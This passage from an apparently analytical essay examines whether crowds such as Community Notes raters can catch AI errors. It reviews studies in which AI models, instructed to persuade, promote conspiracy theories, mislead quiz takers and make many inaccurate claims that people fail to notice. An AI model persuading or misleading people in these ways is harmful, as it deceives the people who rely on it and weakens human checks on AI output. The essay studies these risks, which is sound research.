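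Li and Bakker also checked the sources without relying on raters, using the website Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting. On a scale from 0 to 5, the AI's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' sources 3.21, but the site had ratings for only 58 percent of the AI's links and 38 percent of the human ones. Better sources should make accurate notes more likely, but the Boston note cited Reuters and was still wrong. Style also doesn't seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. Adjusting for length, number of links, readability, emotional tone and toxicity reduced it only from 0.104 to 0.088. But these measures are crude and don't capture whether an argument merely sounds convincing.

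Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Crowd* that raters often mistake fluency for accuracy. They applied three automated tests to human-written health notes, checking whether the cited evidence was relevant, whether the note represented it faithfully, and whether the note was helpful. Only 73 percent of the notes that raters had approved passed all three. This figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because AI models did the judging and a note could fail without being false, for example by making a true claim that its link didn't support. That may be one reason the figure is so much lower than the 97 percent accuracy that human reviewers found for vaccine notes.

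Raters may also be less useful on difficult subjects. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared the tags on each post's top note with how hard the claim seemed to check. As difficulty rose, raters more often complained that the note missed key points, but they were no more likely to call it incorrect or object to its sources. The paper interprets this to mean that difficult claims are hard to rebut completely. Alternatively, notes on harder claims may contain more mistakes that raters don't notice. The tags alone can't show which explanation is right, because nobody independently checked which notes were wrong.

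### The missing accuracy audit

No independent, systematic audit of the accuracy of AI notes appears to exist. Li and Bakker measured ratings and source quality, Purnell measured verdicts, and Miller and colleagues measured verdicts, speed and views. Miller and colleagues cite the vaccine study as evidence that Community Notes are accurate, but that study predates AI writers.

The closest thing to an audit is CJR's 2025 search for faulty AI notes. CJR found numerous notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context, but it didn't estimate how common they were. It reports that raters rejected some notes, such as the one about the end of Trump's presidency, but these contained obvious errors, so they provide little evidence about whether raters catch subtler ones.

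The vaccine study shows that an audit is feasible. According to CIDRAP, the study's reviewers agreed on accuracy for 96 percent of the notes before they discussed their disagreements. An audit of AI notes would need a larger sample than the study's 205 notes. For example, if 3 percent of human notes and 6 percent of AI notes were inaccurate, reviewers would need about 750 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The reviewers should also not know who wrote each note or how raters voted.

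Several tests could help distinguish better notes from more persuasive ones.

| Test | Result if AI notes are better | Result if they are only more persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Experts check displayed notes | Fewer errors than in human notes | At least as many errors |
| Researchers compare approval of AI and human notes that experts found false | No higher for AI notes | Higher for AI notes |
| Raters have to read the linked sources before voting | AI notes keep their lead | The lead shrinks |
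| Developers train a writer further on ratings | Accuracy rises along with ratings | Ratings rise but accuracy doesn't |

Comparing how often raters approve false notes by AI and by people is the most direct test of whether the crowd is a safeguard. An AI writer could make fewer mistakes than people do, but if raters almost never caught those mistakes, the raters would add little protection. To measure this, experts need to check rejected and unrated notes too, because the displayed notes alone don't show how many false ones the raters stopped.

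### The designers' case for human raters

Li and colleagues argue that it matters less who drafts Community Notes because people's trust in them rests on the raters. AI notes, including those from X's own AI writer, have to compete with human ones for the raters' approval. Miller and colleagues say that X's writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers, is subject to the same quotas, and needs the same approval from raters.

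The raters don't approve everything. According to DiResta, only about 9 percent of the notes from X's accounts end up rated helpful, though many of the others lack ratings. The "note not needed" tag is better evidence that raters are selective. Li and Bakker found that their program sometimes took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally and tried to correct them, and raters objected. Human judgment is a check on this kind of mistake, in which the program finds a factual problem but fails to see that nobody needs a correction.

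Raters can also resist notes that are well supported. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes false claims that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement all disputed the story. People and AI programs proposed notes, but none won enough agreement to appear. Polished AI writing evidently doesn't overcome partisan disagreement, but in this case the raters' resistance kept corrections of a false story from the public.

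Since February 2026, X has let raters do more than vote on AI-written notes. Grok drafts "collaborative notes" and can revise them in response to contributors' written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and ratings improved most after it accepted a suggestion that challenged the draft's main claim. Written suggestions could make better use of the few people who know what is wrong with a note, since one expert's correction can change the text even if a majority would have outvoted that expert. But the study again measured improvement by ratings, and collaborative notes appeared less often than ordinary human or AI notes, partly because too few people took part.

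The argument from competition is weaker for posts on which no human proposed a note. Of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42 percent had only AI-written proposals, so raters had no human-written note to compare with the AI's. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some people, but others may never have seen the post or may have lacked the time to research it.

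## How far one persuasive model moves many people the same way

When a crowd sees only an AI's side of a question, its majority can still be right if the persuasion is too weak to change enough votes, or if it pushes some judges one way and others the opposite way. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but mostly on political opinions and never with a crowd that votes.

Persuasion experiments often report an average shift on a scale from 0 to 100. Whether such a shift changes the majority vote depends on where the judges start. Suppose judges rate how likely a false claim is to be true, and everyone who rates it above 50 votes "true". If the ratings form a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 25, about 34 percent vote wrongly. A persuader who raises every rating by 13 points increases that to about 55 percent, so the majority is now wrong. If the ratings average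 30 instead, the same shift raises the wrong votes from 21 to 39 percent, and the majority is still right. The starting points are invented, but 13 points is a realistic shift for a recent AI model in conversation.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 17 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. Averaged across settings, they moved 9.4 points further toward the model's side than people who had no persuasive chat. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them 11.8 points.

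Some participants only read a 200-word message that a model had written. The chats were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than these messages, which implies a shift of about 7 points for the messages. That figure is the better guide for a crowd that reads an AI's output but can't question it, such as the raters on Community Notes.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a second model that predicted, from 56,283 earlier conversations, how far a reply would change someone's mind. They used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised a small, freely available model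 from about 6 points to about 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants to sway a crowd doesn't need a leading company's best model.

The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values did less well. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

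Many of the additional claims were false. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but the March 2025 GPT-4o was accurate only 62 percent of the time when told to use information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training:

| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
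|---|---|---|
| Shift in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who first disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 false claims per conversation in the average setting and 6.6 in the most persuasive ones. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the link is that a model pushed to make many claims runs short of true ones. Whatever the cause, the outputs a crowd most needs to catch are also the ones that persuade people.

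### AI against debating champions

People have always tried to sway votes, so an AI that persuades only as well as a person would be nothing new to a crowd. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades better than people do. They compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions and measured how much participants' views shifted compared with a neutral chat. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

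| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No individual persuader's estimated effect reached the AI average.

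Speed and length explain much of the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

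The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The paper's figures imply that coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. An earlier experiment linked AI's advantage to confident words such as "definitely", but in this paper the AI used fewer of them than the human persuaders did.

Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A larger crowd of such participants would be no better at noticing the false claims.

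### Beliefs about facts

Policy questions have no correct answer, so someone whose view on tax policy was changed by an AI hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs that can be wrong. Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true, and then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

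| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |

The AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth unless the researchers required it to be accurate. Even then, it could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Among the chats with the ordinary GPT-4o, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. Judges who checked such an argument sentence by sentence might find little wrong with it and still reach a false conclusion.

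Unlike the other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist this use, but someone who wants to mislead a crowd can choose a model that doesn't.

Costello and colleagues recruited undecided people, whose average belief in the first study was 55 out of 100 before the chat. The results therefore probably overstate how far AI would move people with firm views. But undecided judges determine the outcome of a close vote.

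### A quiz with right and wrong answers

The experiment closest to a vote on truth is the quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers secretly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants knew that the partner's advice might not be helpful. A follow-up used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

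| Average share of correct answers | Claude study | DeepSeek study |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| AI argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| AI argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 57.8% |

Both models lowered accuracy more when arguing for wrong answers than they raised it when arguing for right ones, partly because people who already get 70 percent right have less room to improve. Human persuaders who were paid to mislead also reduced accuracy, but only to 62.4 percent.

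Nobody combined the quiz takers' answers into majority votes, so a crowd's accuracy has to be calculated. In the tipping-point formula, p0 is the accuracy of judges working alone, 0.702, and p1 is the accuracy of judges whom Claude misled, 0.551. Because p1 is above one half, the majority in a large crowd would still have been right even if Claude had misled every judge. The same is true for DeepSeek, with p1 at 0.578. If every judge had been misled, the majority in a crowd of 101 independent judges would have been right about 85 percent of the time against Claude and 94 percent against DeepSeek.

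This calculation treats every question as equally hard, which they were not. One asked for the first person on the Moon and offered "Lassie Armstrong" as the alternative, while another asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be higher on a future day. Suppose each model had reduced accuracy by the same amount on every question, 15.1 points for Claude and 17.5 for DeepSeek. The share of judges it would have to reach to tip a large majority then depends on how many people get the question right alone:

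| Accuracy alone | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Cannot tip it | Cannot tip it |
| 65% | 99% | 86% |
| 60% | 66% | 57% |
| 55% | 33% | 29% |

So if the model reaches most of the judges, the crowd still gets the right answer on questions that about 70 percent of people can answer unaided, but not on questions that only 60 percent can. The real drop in accuracy was probably larger on questions people knew little about, which would make the hard questions even more vulnerable.

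Claude may well have pushed people's accuracy on the forecasting questions below half, where larger crowds do worse than smaller ones. People whom human persuaders misled got about 62 percent of all questions right but 68.5 percent of the trivia and trick questions. Since forecasts made up roughly a third of the quiz, these people must have got only about half of the forecasts right, and Claude was better at misleading people than the human persuaders were.

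Quiz takers also became harder to mislead as they went on. Their compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while compliance with its right answers didn't fall significantly. People who stayed confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it complied less afterwards, probably because they had caught it misleading them. Extending the trend back to the first question suggests that quiz takers started out only about 48 percent accurate against Claude and 52 percent against DeepSeek. If 101 judges were each 48 percent accurate, their majority would be right only about one time in three.

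That estimate is rough, but it applies to a common arrangement in which a platform asks many people to judge one output each. None of them has had a chance to learn that the model is unreliable. A smaller crowd that had already seen the model make obvious mistakes might do better than a larger one that hadn't.

### Opposed groups move in the same direction

Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*, from a large set of randomized experiments, that people who disagree about politics usually respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their views stay as far apart as before. Even strong persuasion would do little damage to their pooled judgment if it instead pushed half the crowd toward an answer and the other half away from it. Many political scientists used to expect that split because they thought people reinterpret unwelcome evidence until it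 supports what they already believe.

In one of these experiments, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax, under which everyone above a certain income pays the same percentage. They and a group that hadn't read the article then rated the idea from 1 to 7.

| Sample | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 1.13 | 0.54 |
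| Policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

All four groups moved toward Paul's position, even though he was a Republican. "Similar amounts" overstates the similarity, as Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. The effect on Democratic professionals was also small enough to be due to chance. But no group's average moved in the opposite direction, which would be needed for a crowd's errors to cancel. The published version of Coppock's book (2022) describes such backfire as "rare to nonexistent".

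AI persuasion seems to follow the same pattern. Costello and colleagues found that party, ideology, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict how far a person would move, and that better-educated people were only slightly harder to persuade. Attitudes to AI mattered more. People who trusted it moved further, and frequent users moved less. Even in the quarter of participants who were hardest to move, belief ended up 17.5 points higher when the AI argued for a theory than when it argued against it. In the most easily moved quarter, the gap was 39.1 points.

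Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 49 subgroups, defined by characteristics such as demographics and politics, and found that AI was significantly more persuasive in 45 of them. This comparison measures AI's lead over humans rather than its total effect, but it makes it unlikely that a few gullible groups produced the overall result. AI also persuaded many people who started out against the position, with 48 percent of them supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people.

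These results explain why a politically balanced crowd has little protection against an argument that moves both parties the same way. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans would reject a false claim, so a crowd with equal numbers of each rejects it with 62.5 percent of the vote. A partisan argument might raise rejection by 15 points in one party and lower it by 15 in the other, which leaves the total unchanged. But an argument that lowers rejection by 15 points in both parties reduces the total to 47.5 percent, and the crowd accepts the claim.

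A bridging algorithm wouldn't help here either, because the second argument leaves the parties as far apart as before.

Coppock makes an exception for group cues, messages about who supports a position. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. A balanced crowd should therefore help when a model's argument sounds partisan, but a persuader who wants to sway everyone can leave such cues out.

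### One argument for everybody

A persuader could also try to win over different people with different arguments. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) supports this idea. In one of its experiments, people found AI-written political messages more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and said they would give slightly more money to politicians who used those messages. But how persuasive people find a message is weak evidence of whether it changed their minds.

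In experiments that measured changes in opinion, personalizing messages added little. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average. No method of personalization added as much as one point, including those that used the participant's age, gender, party and written reasons for holding an opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

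One generic argument is therefore nearly as dangerous to a crowd as a hundred personal ones, and it requires no data about the judges. But it is easier to expose, because anyone who finds the mistake can point it out to everyone else who read the same text, whereas judges who each chat privately with a model don't see what it told the others.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from interactive messages. This conflicts with Hackenburg's much larger study, which found chats far more persuasive than written messages. If that advantage is real, it probably comes more from chats containing more information and letting the model answer each person's objections than from the model knowing who the person is.

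### How much the objections weaken the inference

These experiments fall well short of showing that a persuasive model would defeat a real crowd. Most of them measured attitudes rather than judgments of fact. Moving someone from 40 to 53 on a question about taxes doesn't show that a similar argument would change their mind about the date of a video. The quiz and conspiracy experiments partly address this objection, because both found large effects on factual questions. But the attitude figures still don't reliably predict how many votes a model would change.

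Persuasion can also affect attitudes and actions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the strategies that moved attitudes most were not the ones that moved behaviour most. Costello and colleagues found that AI that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief considerably but did little to make people willing to post in support of them. AI that argued against the theories had a large effect on both. People seem to be more careful with what they say in public than with what they privately believe. An anonymous vote is probably closer to private belief, so asking judges to sign their verdicts might make them more cautious, though no one appears to have tested this with AI outputs.

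Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This matters a great deal for elections, but hardly at all for a judge who votes straight after reading. A platform could ask people to vote again later, but it would have to wait a long time, because in the 2025 experiments more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

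The researchers paid participants for their attention, and the conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people scrolling through a social network would spend that long arguing with an AI about housing policy. The effects are likely to be smaller for volunteers who glance at a short note, perhaps below the 7 points for a written message, since participants in that experiment were also paid to read. This objection is much weaker for a paid panel of human raters, because a company that hires people to evaluate its model's answers is paying for the same kind of attention that made persuasion work in these studies.

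Finally, people outside an experiment can look things up and hear the other side. Liu and colleagues banned their quiz takers from searching the web, so the drop to 55 percent describes judges who had only their own knowledge and what the model told them. After the ordinary GPT-4o had promoted a conspiracy theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims lowered belief by 15.4 points, to below its starting level. But that correction came immediately, and the false claims were already known. Real judges would need someone to find the errors first, which a second AI could help with by arguing the opposite case.

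A general warning is easier to provide, because nobody has to know which claims are false. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 participants, some of whom read a short notice that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may therefore give biased or selective information. The warning made people less susceptible to AI persuasion. Its value to a crowd depends on whether it makes judges doubt false arguments more than true ones. A warning that weakened both equally would also reduce how much the crowd improves when a model is right.

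## Judges who consult the same few models

In the persuasion experiments, researchers exposed the judges to a model. Judges can also consult one on their own, for example by asking a chatbot whether a note is accurate before they vote on it. If most of a crowd asks the same few models, one model's mistake can be repeated in dozens of votes, even when nobody is trying to mislead the judges.

### How often people adopt a wrong answer

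Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how readily people adopt a chatbot's mistakes. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven short reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Two-thirds could consult a chatbot on the same page. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 percent of the time.

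That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. The table also includes a later experiment with 450 people, some of whom earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
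| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points. People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, so if the whole drop came from those puzzles, accuracy on them fell by about 27 points.

Shaw and Nave didn't pool the answers, but we can estimate the result of a majority vote from their figures if we assume that all the puzzles were equally hard and that people erred independently once they had the advice. Without the chatbot, a majority of 101 people would have been right about 20 percent of the time. With it, the majority would almost always have been right when the chatbot was right and wrong when it was wrong, so the vote would have been about as accurate as a single query to the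 chatbot.

Bonuses and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 percent. Even so, by the same calculation, a majority of 101 motivated people would be right only about 18 percent of the time when the chatbot was wrong, compared with almost always when unaided. Immediate feedback also requires someone to know the answers already, which is rare when a crowd is checking a new claim.

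A second set of experiments let people decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. In the conditions without money at stake, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2 percent. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI averaged 30 out of 100, and people with it averaged 76. If only some members of a crowd had consulted the AI, giving confident judges more weight would therefore have favored the answers copied from it.

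In the last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without money at stake, every hundred responses divided as follows:

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 27 | 38 |
| AI answer displayed | 1 | 7 | 92 |

Anyone counting the first set would notice that a third of the crowd didn't know the answer, but someone counting the second set would not. The wrong answers probably clustered too, because everyone saw one of only three stored AI responses to each question.

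### Dependence is different from harm

Neither study estimates how AI advice affects people on average. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't be sensible reliance on an accurate tool. A model that answered the film questions correctly would presumably have raised accuracy, because people would have been just as willing to copy it.

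Shaw and Nave's results support this. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles in the first experiment, compared with 46 percent for people without it. By the same figures, any chatbot that was right on more than 36 percent of the puzzles would have raised the average person's score. Both studies establish that people's accuracy rises and falls with the model's. A pooled verdict is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, and a crowd can lose that ability even if using the model improves its answers on most questions.

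### Whether different models make different mistakes

Dependence would do less damage if judges used different models and those models failed on different questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this with three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model gave the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes".

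Three such models count as about 1.2 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of judges, 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77). Spiro's figure of about 1.3 matches 1/0.77, the limit the formula approaches as more such models are added.

Some of the 0.77 correlation Spiro found must come from the outcomes themselves, though, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. If two models forecast coin tosses, and their guesses scattered independently around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, since both would be too low whenever the coin came up heads and too high whenever it came up tails. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but a fair comparison would need people answering the same questions.

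Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Metaculus crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, while the models' ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, so many of the outcomes could be predicted better than the models predicted them. The crowd may have done better partly because its forecasters could follow the news while a question was open.

Those three models are now old, and newer measurements come from AI systems that judge other models' answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had single models vote several times on which of two answers was better. The nine AI judges mentioned earlier correspond to an average correlation of about 0.39.

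| Votes | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies' models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Nine AI judges | about 0.39 | 2.2 |
| One MiniMax model voting five times | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| One Qwen3 model voting five times | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |

The tasks and definitions of error differ between these rows, so they don't show a trend over time. They do suggest that asking several models is slightly better than asking one model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues also tried juries that mixed model families, and these too did worse than independent voters would have.

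Current models are not identical. Sasahara and colleagues cite studies in which pairs of leading models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of multiple-choice questions. But a crowd needs the models to differ on the questions they get wrong, which overall disagreement doesn't measure. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three often got the easier questions right, and all three failed on the hardest.

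### Looking for the models' errors in a real crowd

Spiro then looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecast just before that month with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved toward the truth, as the forecasts of any crowd following events would. Once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining movement toward the models' answers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

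This result is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated, and he calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced, and far more accurate than the models they might have copied. The site's crowd forecast is a type of median, which barely moves if a minority of forecasters copy a chatbot.

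The test also has a timing problem. The second forecast came only two or three months after ChatGPT appeared, but Spiro generated the models' answers in 2025. The test could therefore find an influence only if the chatbot of early 2023 leaned the same way as the 2025 models.

Spiro also compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters overestimated the chance of "yes" most on roughly the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. There were only five topics, so much of this correlation could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the models learned their biases from human writing, and a judge who consults one may hear an existing prejudice repeated and mistake it for confirmation.

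### A case where advice made errors less alike

AI help doesn't always make people's errors more similar. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that trained 336 medical novices at a Chinese hospital to tell malignant from benign growths on lung scans. Some had AI help during a 25-minute training workshop, some while diagnosing 30 new scans, some at both stages and some at neither. The AI marked the growth, estimated the probability of cancer and listed features such as the growth's size. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

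The researchers then formed every possible committee of three within each group and took each committee's majority diagnosis. They compared the committees' accuracy with that expected from three people who were individually as accurate but made independent errors.

| AI help | One novice | Committee of three | If errors were independent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
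| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

AI help during diagnosis raised accuracy and more than halved the shortfall. The novices already shared a tendency to call benign scans malignant, which the AI corrected. Committees made this error on 41.5 percent of benign scans without help, and on only 13.2 percent with help during diagnosis. However, the share of cancers they missed rose from 17.5 to 21.6 percent. Committees that had help at both stages missed only 9.1 percent and were more accurate overall than the AI.

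Help during training, by contrast, made individuals a little more accurate but also made their errors more alike, perhaps because everyone had learned from the same ten annotated cases. The committees still improved, because the gain in individual accuracy outweighed the greater similarity of their errors. Some of the shortfall in every group also comes from scans that were hard for everybody, which the benchmark doesn't account for.

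A second experiment with 240 novices found that AI help during diagnosis could still benefit people after it was removed. People who had the AI for only the first 15 scans scored 87.7 percent on the remaining 15, compared with 77.8 percent for people who never had it. Committees of people who had lost the AI fell short by 2.6 points instead of 5.2.

These novices treated the AI's advice very differently than Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers did. In the group with help only during diagnosis, they disagreed with the AI in 67 percent of judgments on the scans it got wrong and 23 percent on the scans it got right. Each scan had only two possible diagnoses, so disagreeing with a wrong AI meant being right. It may have helped that they had just had a lecture and a workshop on the subject, the scan stayed in front of them, the best performers won a prize, and the researchers had warned them that the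 AI made mistakes. It may also have helped that the AI gave a probability and measurements, without a fluent argument for its conclusion. However, the AI was wrong on only five scans, so the comparison depends heavily on those cases.

### Asking several advisers at once

A careful judge might consult several models and compare their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers with 260 Japanese crowd workers. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. For each one, they recorded their own prediction, read the advisers' predictions one by one, and gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70 percent of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

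Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on income, and the median rose from 64 to 68 percent on dating. The differences on reoffending could have been due to chance. Five advisers brought no further gain in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people found three-to-two splits confusing. The fourth and fifth advisers may also have added little new information, because the researchers had built all the advisers from the same 500 training cases.

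The table gives the share of people who started with the right answer and kept it after most of their three advisers gave a wrong one. This is the most important result for a crowd.

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser roughly doubled the share of people who kept a correct answer. Some participants described feeling pressure from the panel, while others said they had just counted votes. In a second study with 88 more people, giving the advisers human names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy.

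Whether it is reasonable to defer to a unanimous panel depends on how independent its members are. Three independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time are right 93 percent of the time when they all agree, but only 70 percent of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Consulting several models therefore helps when they make different mistakes, because their disagreement gives the judge a reason to pause. But consulting several models that share an error may make a judge who was right more likely to switch to the wrong answer.

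### Ballots filled in by a model

Paid raters and survey respondents have a particular reason to let a model judge for them, since a copied answer often pays the same and takes less time. When Marcoccia and colleagues offered AI answers to people recruited through the survey site Prolific, the participants asked for them on an average of 5.4 out of six questions. When each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one cost ten cents, they still asked for AI answers on an average of 4.9 questions.

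Those participants were allowed to use a chatbot. Raters who aren't allowed to can still open one in another window, and researchers try to prevent this. Tsuchiya and Baba banned generative AI during their experiment, and Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside aids. These studies don't measure what share of votes in an ordinary paid panel comes from a model, because a ban doesn't show how many people break it and the experiments with a built-in chatbot measure only open use.

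What outsourcing does to a count of votes depends on how many models are involved and how often they fail together. Suppose 55 of 100 raters judge for themselves and are right 60 percent of the time, while the other 45 copy an answer from one of three chatbots, 15 from each. On average, the votes divide like this:

| Chatbots that are wrong | Right votes | Wrong votes |
|---|---|---|
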